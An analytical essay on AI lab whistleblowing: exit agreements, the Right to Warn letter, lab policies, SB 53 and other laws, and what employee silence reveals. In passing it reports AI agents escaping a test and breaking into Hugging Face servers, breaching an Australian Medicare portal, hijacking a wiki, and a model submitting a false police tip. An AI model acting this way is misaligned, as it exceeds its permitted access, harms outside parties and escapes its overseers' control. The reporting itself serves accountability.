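Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting and governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. When he left, he received a non-disparagement agreement that he had to sign to be sure of keeping his vested shares. The agreement also forbade him to reveal that it existed.

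Kokotajlo refused to sign. He said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and the *New York Times* later valued them at about $1.7 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that April, has said that he also declined to sign. Neither is known to have had other wealth to fall back on. Some people will therefore risk a large financial loss to speak, but these two were unusual.

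Jacob Hilton, another researcher, had left about a year earlier and signed the agreement. He later said he signed only to avoid losing his vested shares. For more than a year, he couldn't criticise the company or tell anyone why he wasn't criticising it.

The news outlet Vox published the terms on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said that the clause should never have been there, that he was embarrassed, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel shares or keep their owners out of share sales. Chief executives sign many long documents without reading every clause, so his signature doesn't prove that he lied. Vox also reported that OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign, and had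 warned one who asked for more time that refusing could affect their shares.

Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual. It also dropped the terms from its standard exit papers.

OpenAI still controlled who could sell shares. Hilton pointed out that a company that can shut former employees out of tender offers can punish them without cancelling any shares. He asked OpenAI for a legally enforceable promise of equal access, and said the public shouldn't expect former employees to be candid until it made one. CNBC reported in June that OpenAI had set much lower limits on sales by former employees than by current ones. The company then said both groups would have the same limits.

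The episode is a good test of whether staff act as a check. Everyone who read the exit papers could see that the terms were harsh. People had been signing the papers since at least early 2023, but the public learned of the terms only in May 2024, after somebody had refused to sign. A few people then spoke up and got the policy changed within days, so the fourth condition can hold quite well once the third does.

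While the agreements lasted, they also made former employees' silence almost useless as evidence about a lab's leaders. If nearly everyone who leaves a lab has to sign away the right to criticise it, former staff will be quiet whether the leaders are honest or not. Outsiders didn't know to ignore the silence, because the agreements were secret.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and two had ties to Google DeepMind. They argued that the labs know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have little obligation to tell anyone, and can't be relied on to do so voluntarily. Employees are therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements keep them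 from speaking.

The letter asked labs to commit to four principles. Labs should not forbid or punish criticism about risks, including by withholding vested shares. They should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and they should support open criticism as long as staff protect trade secrets. The last and most ambitious principle was that labs should not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

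Few lab leaders would find that easy to accept, because an employee might publish secrets that help a competitor or a hostile government over a danger that turns out not to exist. The letter's safeguards were that publication would be a last resort and that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. These still leave a lot to the judgement of one worried person, but the alternative is to let the leaders whose conduct is in question decide.

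All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, as did two of the former employees. They withheld their names even though they were asking for permission to criticise, a much milder step than accusing anybody of misconduct, and even though OpenAI had apologised two weeks earlier for silencing people.

The only current lab employee who signed by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose parent company is publicly traded. This fits the idea that private shares give staff more reason to stay silent, but he is only one person. Nanda also said he had no particular warning to give about his current or former employers, so he risked less than someone with a complaint would.

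### What Anthropic disclosed

Nanda had previously worked at Anthropic, which also turned out to have used non-disparagement agreements. At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that he knew from private information that Anthropic had asked some employees to sign agreements they couldn't disclose.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the forum a few days later. He said Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested shares, but had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He accepted that this conflicted with the company's mission, and said Anthropic had been removing the terms since the start of June. Anyone who had signed could now say so, and the company would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

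Nanda then disclosed that he had signed one when he left in 2022. McCandlish had described some past agreements as unclear about whether people could reveal them, but Nanda said his explicitly forbade it.

Anthropic offered people extra money to sign, and those who refused kept everything they had already earned. OpenAI threatened to take away what people had already earned if they refused. Refusing therefore cost much less at Anthropic, but the silence of someone who had signed was just as hard for an outsider to interpret.

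Anthropic went further that October. It revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models, to promise that any non-disparagement clause it offered would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause existed. This is an improvement, but the promise is about safety concerns, so an employee who thought the leaders had misled investors about revenue might not be sure it protected her.

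The timing also slightly weakens the case for regarding Anthropic's staff as a check. The company started removing the terms only after the scandal at OpenAI, and explained them publicly only after someone outside the company raised the matter. The agreements had become routine even though many of Anthropic's early employees had left OpenAI over its leaders' conduct.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

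By 2026, contracts were less of an obstacle to speaking out, but employees could still lose their jobs. On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety.

Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine its internal records, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

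The trouble seems to have started with a leak about Astra, a new OpenAI model. On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra's design improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to humans. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of what followed. OpenAI set out to find the source. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI reportedly suspected them of passing details of model designs to an outside safety researcher. Some of the chats with that researcher had disappearing messages turned on.

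On the day OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, it said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). A week later, the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

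OpenAI has not published what each person did. The table gives the reasons that the three say they heard, and their replies.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
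| Balesni | Agreements between labs to keep models' reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, opened one email by accident and reported this within minutes |

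In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny that they were The Information's source. They argue that the article damaged their efforts to get labs to agree limits on models that nobody can monitor. They had heard rumours about a memo to the board, but say OpenAI never raised it with them.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the three broke its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with METR, an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader strongly agreed with what the three recommended and wrote that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

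Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three and cited their handling of information. They disagree about whether the three broke a clear rule and whether OpenAI's stated reason was the real one. The account of the phone and chat searches comes from the *Wall Street Journal*. An outsider trying to settle the argument would need to see the policies as they stood in August and the messages, some of which no longer exist.

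Each account has some support. A company tracing a leak has good reason to worry about disappearing messages to an outsider, although many people who work on AI safety use them out of habit. Wang accepts that she opened a sensitive email. But Korbak says that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, which is an odd way to treat somebody who has broken a clear rule. Three people who worked on safety also lost their jobs together over what sound like three different offences. An attempt to silence them would explain this, but so would a leak investigation that found a different problem with each of them.

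None of the three had publicly accused OpenAI's leaders of misconduct before losing their jobs, so the case is evidence of how risky it feels to talk to outsiders, and only indirectly of what happens to people who expose wrongdoing. In 2025 leogao, the OpenAI employee who replied to Kovarik, thought that people there didn't really lose their jobs for caring about extinction risk. Colleagues who believe the three will now be less sure of that.

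### The effect on those who stay

Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak, because conduct that was normal one month led to sudden dismissal the next. People who have just lost their jobs aren't neutral witnesses to the mood at the company, but the effect they describe doesn't depend on their innocence. As long as OpenAI keeps the details private, remaining staff can't tell which conversation or message was the mistake, so the safest response is to talk less to everyone outside.

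OpenAI may have decent reasons to keep the details private, such as protecting its secrets or avoiding a lawsuit. It could still publish clear rules for working with outside safety groups, as the three asked. The rules would reassure careful staff that they have nothing to fear if the company's account is true, and would make it harder for the company to invent another pretext if it isn't.

Safety staff are a small part of the workforce, but their fear of speaking up does disproportionate damage. They are the people who can compare the results of a failed test with what the company publishes, while an engineer elsewhere in the company could feel free to speak and have nothing to report. Safety staff also talk to the outside evaluators who might notice the same discrepancy.

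Losing a job for reporting misconduct also harms some employees much more than others. A well-known AI researcher can probably find another highly paid position within weeks, though a rival lab may hesitate to hire somebody with a reputation for leaking. Employees on the common H-1B work visa normally have 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the United States.

Encouragingly, the three criticised OpenAI under their own names within about a week of leaving. When Hilton left in 2023, he felt he had to sign away his right to do that. The reforms of 2024 therefore seem to have helped people who have already lost their jobs, although they did nothing to make those jobs more secure.

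Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. The letter contained 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November.

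According to the same letter, which cites the *New York Times*, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. An outsider who heard nothing from OpenAI's staff that spring might have wrongly concluded that they had no serious concerns.

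## Whether a report reaches anyone who can act

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in had seen a problem, recognised it and reported it, but the break-in still happened. A report is only useful if it reaches someone who has the power to act and uses that power (the effect condition). Whether it does depends heavily on where the employee takes it. A chief executive employs the company's managers and lawyers and works closely with its directors, but has no authority over a regulator or a newspaper.

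### Managers and company lawyers

Three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the SEC had first tried to get the problem fixed inside their company, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is a Berlin nonprofit that advises lab staff who are thinking of reporting something.

Telling a manager works well when the company wants to fix the problem, but badly when the people responsible for it are higher in the same chain of command. The LedgerX report about Alameda's special treatment ended up with Nishad Singh, one of the four people in on the fraud.

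Company lawyers have a different problem: their client is the company. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's original reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the whistleblower sued. FTX's lawyers settled with whistleblowers without properly investigating their claims.

The company's interest can coincide with the whistleblower's, though. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, describes a Justice Department programme under which a company can usually expect to avoid prosecution if it reports its own misconduct within 120 days of an internal complaint and meets the other conditions. A lawyer who cares only about the company may therefore have good reason to expose a dishonest executive. But somebody has to approve that decision, and a company's top lawyer usually reports to the chief executive.

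### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI's 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) replaced a three-page policy published in October 2024. The new policy lets staff report misconduct to a manager, to personnel or legal staff, to the Compliance team, or anonymously through a hotline that Compliance runs. Investigators first check for conflicts of interest. They may tell the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegation is, and at the end they take their findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on an outcome.

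It isn't clear who the appropriate manager would be if the accused were the chief executive. Sensible investigators would go to the board, but the policy doesn't oblige them to. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the remaining gaps, including the lack of a separate process for accusations against senior leaders and the lack of any right to appeal. AIWI still considered the policy the most comprehensive at any leading lab, and found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations.

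Concerns about AI safety get a lighter process. Compliance checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and can then close the matter or pass it to senior leadership or a board committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. That is reasonable for most safety concerns, which are disagreements about risk. It is much less suitable when an employee thinks an executive gave the decision-makers false information, so it matters a lot whether Compliance treats her report as a safety concern or as misconduct.

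Anthropic has published a narrower policy that covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that other policies, not public at the time, cover lawbreaking and other misconduct. Under the published policy, staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider, and the reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. When it revised the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024, Anthropic promised a way to take reports about that officer's conduct to the board.

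Google DeepMind considers its whistleblowing policy public because Google publishes its code of conduct. AIWI disagrees, and in January 2026 listed DeepMind among the labs that had not yet published one. The best information about DeepMind's internal rules comes from *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, a survey published in November 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Each company answered for itself. The table combines those answers with the published policies.

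| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What outsiders can read | The full policy | The policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Google's code of conduct |
| Explicitly covers misleading outsiders about AI capabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadlines | Acknowledgement in 2 working days and an update in 30 days, for misconduct | No answer | Acknowledgement in 7 days, an update in 30 and an outcome in 90 |
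| Protects former employees | Only where EU law requires it | Yes | Yes |
| Contract terms that could deter public warnings about AI safety | Confidentiality terms, and mutual non-disparagement in some cases | None | Some limits on public disclosure |

OpenAI's policy covers fraud and any breach of the law, so its staff can report a misleading statement despite the "no" in the second row. An employee might still hesitate to report a statement that is misleading but perhaps legal.

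All three labs said that the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without asking for approval. If this is true, it matters more than anything in the table, but outsiders can't check it. Google DeepMind has an advantage regardless of its policy, because it is part of a larger company and a report about its head can go to people at Google who don't work for him. At OpenAI and Anthropic, only the board is above the chief executive.

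### Directors

A board can fire the chief executive, so it is the most powerful body inside a company that an employee can report to. Going to the board worked for WorldCom's internal auditors, but the Theranos director whom Cheung and Shultz approached dismissed their concerns.

Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, thought the testing project was too small and the safety measures ineffective. He took these concerns to OpenAI's board, and says in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that OpenAI removed him from the project as a result. Leopold Aschenbrenner also took security concerns to the board. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, says on the same podcast that OpenAI penalised Aschenbrenner partly for doing so. OpenAI has denied that Aschenbrenner's security concerns led to his dismissal.

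SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large AI developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks and violations of the law itself. According to the text on FindLaw, the company must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but leave out any officer or director whom the report accuses. It must also send monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

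This is a real improvement on a hotline whose reports go only to one executive. However, the accused person's close colleagues still see the report, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the sender. Identifying them wouldn't be difficult if only a few safety staff knew the facts.

### Whether staff know these channels exist

AIWI has surveyed staff at the leading labs, and Koch described the early results on Labenz's podcast in 2025. Among respondents whose companies claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, 55% didn't know it existed. More than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and about half had little confidence that they could judge whether something was a serious risk. None were confident that the government would understand a report and act on it.

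Koch gave these percentages while the survey was still open and didn't give a sample size. He mentions talking to 170 governance researchers and some insiders, but he consulted them before setting up AIWI's services, not as part of the survey. If only 20 people had answered, the true share who didn't know about their company's policy could easily be anywhere between a third and three-quarters. AIWI also sent the survey partly through its own network, whose members probably know more about whistleblowing than their colleagues do, so awareness across the labs could be lower than the results suggest.

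Awareness has probably improved since then, because Anthropic has published a policy, OpenAI has expanded its own, and SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, through permanent notices or in writing every year. A newer survey by AIWI and Coventry University was still collecting answers in June 2026.

Staff who know about the channels may still not trust them. One insider told AIWI that someone who filed a formal report would probably face subtle consequences rather than be fired. According to Koch, staff at one lab seemed unsure whether they were allowed to go to the board.

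### What California protects

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who reasonably believe someone has broken a law and report it to a government agency, or to someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. It doesn't cover contractors, whom labs often use to test models.

Under SB 53, employees can report more kinds of misconduct as breaches of the law. Developers of the most powerful models, if their revenue is above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. A company could therefore break the law by leaving failed tests out of a safety report or by skipping a test that its framework requires. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that the law protects any employee who reports such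 a breach to the authorities. Labs can change their frameworks if they publish a justification, but until they do, they must keep promises that used to be voluntary.

SB 53 also protects some reports of danger when nobody has broken a law, but only if they come from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The Institute thinks the definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only a few people on the safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

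The danger must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out without meaningful human supervision, so an employee who expects criminals to use a model for a huge cyberattack isn't covered.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Such concerns would not normally amount to a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so to be protected she would probably need to have reported a breach of some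 other law.

Where SB 53 does apply, it makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a trivial sum for a large lab, but she can also sue for damages.

Protection also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a report. The Institute points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a company has broken no law, and that the state emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make those companies change anything. These gaps support the respondents who doubted that the government would act on their reports.

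### Federal, European and financial rules

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of these gaps. It would protect staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 people. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in the Senate (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

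The Act was still only a proposal in August 2026. In June, two of its sponsors had introduced nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered its best chance of reaching a vote. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August, listed only one AI law as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic openly supported SB 53.

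The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 covers many more people, including former employees, contractors, suppliers and job applicants. It applies to breaches of EU law, and Koch expected it to cover the EU's AI Act from August 2026. The EU opened a secure reporting tool for such breaches in late 2025. The directive helps the many lab employees who live in California and work under American contracts much less.

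The SEC is the only one of these authorities that pays whistleblowers. A person whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. A whistleblower could therefore receive $10 million to $30 million from a $100 million penalty, at least as much as a typical Anthropic employee's shares seem to be worth. The programme covers private companies that mislead investors, as Theranos did, so OpenAI's staff can use it. But Debevoise reports that the SEC paid only $60 million in awards in the 2025 financial year, a steep fall, and that by March 2026 it had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current chairman.

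Most people who report misconduct start inside the company, which can also leave them unprotected. The Supreme Court has ruled that the law behind these awards protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Employees of listed companies who report fraud internally can rely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act instead. Anthropic's staff have therefore had better protection since November than OpenAI's.

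The table shows who can use each law and what falls outside it.

| Law | Who can use it | Misconduct that falls outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Deception that breaks no statute or regulation, and most breaches of private contracts |
| SB 53's protection for reports of danger | Employees who deal with critical safety incidents | Financial deception, and dangers below the threshold |
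| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees, and contractors in the defence-bill version | Dishonesty that breaks no law and creates no substantial danger |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers and others | Anything that doesn't breach EU law |
| SEC programme | Anyone with original information | Lies about safety that wouldn't matter to investors |

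A chief executive's lie to the board doesn't fit well under any of these. It may breach a duty to the company, and OpenAI tells staff in its policy that California's hotline accepts reports of such breaches. But an employee would need a lawyer to tell her whether she was protected, and she is also least likely to know about this kind of misconduct.

The words an employee uses to raise concerns can also affect whether the law protects them. Koch describes a Google employee who lost their job after raising concerns about research misconduct and later reached a settlement. The employee had happened to use the word "fraud" in some internal emails, which helped establish a reasonable belief that a crime had taken place and so brought legal protection.

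### Journalists

Accused leaders have less control over the press than over any other channel for reporting misconduct. Press reports helped bring down Theranos and got OpenAI to change its exit agreements. A reporter at Transformer who has worked with many whistleblowers writes that they usually go to the media only after complaining informally and then through an official channel.

An employee has the least legal protection when she goes to the press. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. OpenAI's policy lists leaks to the media as a form of misconduct, so an employee who gives a journalist evidence of wrongdoing could be investigated herself. EU law may protect her if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, if the danger is imminent, or if she reasonably fears retaliation or the destruction of evidence. She could also lose an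 SEC award, because the agency, according to Koch, may no longer treat information as original once it is public.

Companies can also keep a source quiet after publication. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, published a book criticizing the company, its owner, Meta, used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting the book.

### Whether hotlines and rewards work

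In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied records from NAVEX, the internal hotline provider that Anthropic uses. American companies whose staff made more internal reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in settlements. Frequent reporting therefore seems to be a good sign. The hotlines may have helped managers fix problems early, but better-run companies may also have fewer serious problems and staff who trust the hotline.

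Most hotline reports also concern colleagues or working conditions, which leaders are usually happy to deal with, so the study is weaker evidence about what happens when a report accuses the leaders.

The evidence on rewards is stronger. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines court rulings that made rewards under the False Claims Act more attractive in some parts of the United States. Whistleblowers there filed more lawsuits, and a larger share of the suits ended in a settlement, which suggests that the money did not mainly attract weak claims. The high share of healthcare frauds that employees expose is consistent with this. No comparable reward exists for reporting that a lab lied about safety, unless the lie also deceived investors or the government as a customer.

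AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues showing that people who reported internally bring more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI suggests that reporting internally may be riskier than going to the authorities. That could be right, but most whistleblowers start internally, so internal reporters would bring most of the cases even if both routes were equally risky.

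### Two incidents that outsiders heard about late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

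Those dates don't show when anyone at OpenAI first knew. If engineers noticed in June and told their managers, the delay was a failure of the effect condition. If nobody noticed until the company searched its old records, the staff had nothing to report. In either case, the Australian government would have heard nothing that summer.

Koch (2026) writes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about its agents hijacking a German-language wiki, until outside investigators found out. At least some employees must have known for the company to keep quiet, but outsiders exposed the incident. OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. Koch campaigns for whistleblowers and is a harsh critic of the company, but Altman has said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

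Anthropic's case looks more like a failure to notice. In July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In October, Anthropic published an account of this and similar incidents.

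An AI agent can do something serious while no employee is watching, so this kind of incident can stay hidden without anyone keeping it secret. Anthropic's thousands of employees could not act as a check on the false tip until one of them, or one of the company's monitoring systems, found it in the records.

Neither incident was leadership misconduct in itself, but a decision to hide one from people the company had a duty to tell would be. An employee frustrated by the delay would have had trouble finding protection. Neither incident seems to meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. She could have argued that the Medicare breach broke laws against computer intrusion, but her protection would have depended on a court agreeing.

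### What silence is worth in numbers

An outsider who hears nothing can't tell whether staff had nothing to report or whether their reports never left the company. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies are committing fraud, so an outsider starts by giving each a 10% chance of being fraudulent. If people expose a fraction *d* of the frauds and never raise a false alarm, the chance that an unexposed company is committing fraud is 0.1 × (1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.1 × *d*). The table gives the result for four values of *d*.

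| Whose silence, and how much fraud they expose | Frauds exposed | Frauds still hidden | Chance that a silent company is fraudulent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's, if they expose a third | 33 | 67 | 6.9% |
| Staff's, if they expose 4% | 4 | 96 | 9.6% |
| Staff's, if they report 80% internally and a quarter of those reports get out | 20 | 80 | 8.2% |
| Staff's, if they expose 80% | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |

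The 10%, the third and the 4% come from research on American corporate fraud, and the other rates are invented. At the historical rate, silence from staff lowers the estimated probability of misconduct only from 10% to 9.6%. Silence from everyone, including journalists and auditors, lowers it considerably more. If staff were as forthcoming as their supporters think, their silence would be very reassuring, but it would be much less so if three-quarters of their reports stopped at a manager or a lawyer.

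The 4% figure excludes employees who secretly tipped off a journalist or regulator, but doubling it to 8% would lower the suspicion only to 9.3%. The figures also assume that a fraud has had time to come out. Wells Fargo's misconduct went on for years before it became a national scandal, so silence about what leaders did last month is even weaker evidence of innocence than the table indicates.

The rates at AI labs could also be higher or lower than those at large listed companies. A lack of reports from outsiders is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong at a private lab than at a listed company, because fewer outsiders could notice a problem.

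An outsider could justify a much higher figure for a particular lab only with evidence that reports there reach people who act on them. AIWI has asked the labs to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to those reports. None of the major labs published this information when the campaign began in 2025, and one responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

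## What staff ratings, departures and testimony reveal

Very few employees ever blow the whistle, so the absence of a whistleblower reveals little. Many more review their employer online, sell its shares, resign, or tell outsiders that their bosses are honest. An employee with only a vague suspicion can do most of these things at little risk, so these actions might reveal misconduct that nobody has reported.

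### Employee reviews

In the best-known test, *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) asked whether the wording of anonymous staff reviews on Glassdoor could predict which companies would later commit violations. According to *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*, they used reviews of more than 4,000 listed companies from 2008 to 2016, with a vocabulary of over 11,500 words. Software picked out the words that were more common in reviews of companies with later violations than in reviews of similar companies without them. These words included "bureaucracy", "favoritism", "hostile" and "strict", according to Good Jobs First, whose database of corporate penalties the researchers used.

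Campbell and Shang turned the words into a risk score and tested it on data the software hadn't been trained on. The score rose before violations came to light and fell while regulators were dealing with them. It improved predictions even after the researchers accounted for a company's size, performance, industry, press coverage and past violations. It also predicted whistleblower complaints.

Staff experience many corporate violations themselves, such as unsafe workplaces or unpaid overtime, and need no special access to know about them. Staff ratings that predict these violations well might be much worse at predicting whether a chief executive will lie to investors.

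Zhou and Makridis's *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* used Glassdoor data from 2008 to 2016 and found that employees' overall ratings of their company fell by 0.20 standard deviations during periods of financial misconduct. That is a small change. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random review from the misconduct years would be worse than a random earlier one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

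The fall was concentrated among older employees, those in the company's headquarters state, and those more likely to be managers. This fits the cases of FTX and WorldCom, where the people who knew something mostly worked closely with the company's finances. The pattern also suggests that outsiders should pay more attention to which employees are unhappy than to average satisfaction.

Ratings could fall for reasons other than staff noticing a fraud. *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting* (2017) argues that a bad culture itself makes false accounts more likely. Staff under impossible targets may hate their jobs and also cheat. A failing business can make employees miserable and tempt its executives to hide the losses. Low ratings could help an investor predict fraud whichever explanation is right. But unless ratings fell because staff noticed the fraud, they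 don't support the idea that employees would know about misconduct.

### Resignations and company stock

*The Economic Consequences of Financial Misreporting* measures two reactions with greater consequences for employees: leaving the company and getting rid of its stock. It studies American companies that later had to correct their accounts, comparing the years of misreporting with the three years before.

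The researchers studied turnover using 374 corrections announced between 2007 and 2015. Companies don't usually publish how many people leave, so the researchers used the share of stock options that ordinary staff forfeited, which mostly happens when someone leaves. To study stock holdings, they used 354 corrections and the value of company shares per employee in retirement plans. The table compares their results with those of Zhou and Makridis.

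| Staff behaviour | During the misconduct | After it became public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall Glassdoor rating | Down 0.20 standard deviations | Down 0.32 standard deviations |
| Staff turnover | Up 13% | Up 30% |
| Company stock in retirement plans, per employee | Down 30% | Down 66% |

In every row, staff reacted more strongly after the news came out than while the misconduct was happening. They must have been reacting partly to the scandal's consequences, such as a damaged reputation, though the researchers found no sign that layoffs or falling share prices explained the rise in turnover. The simplest explanation is that most employees learned about the misconduct when the public did.

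Staff also couldn't tell how serious the misreporting was. While it continued, turnover rose no more at companies with serious misstatements, such as fraud, than at those with milder ones. Turnover at the two groups differed only after the announcement.

The early effects are less certain than the later ones. The 13% rise in turnover was only marginally significant, although it held up when the researchers compared the companies with others of similar size, age and industry. The early fall in stockholdings didn't hold up in that comparison, so something that affected all companies might explain it. The 30% figure for that fall also comes from a model of proportional changes, in which a plan with very little company stock can count as much as a plan with a lot. The simple average fell by about 11%, from $7,125 per employee to $6,326.

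### False alarms

Even a real effect may be useless for judging one company. If 115 of every 1,000 employees leave in a normal year, a 13% rise means 15 more departures, which a competitor's hiring spree could easily cause. This is a particular problem at AI labs, where bidding wars have pushed pay for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). A lab could lose a tenth of its best people because Meta made them offers.

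Stock sales are no easier to interpret. Many of Anthropic's employees have nearly all their wealth in the company, and most financial advisers would tell them to sell some of their stock as soon as they can. A wave of selling in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that staff had lost faith in the leaders. Finance staff selling much faster than engineers with similar holdings would be more informative, but outsiders are unlikely to see sales broken down by department.

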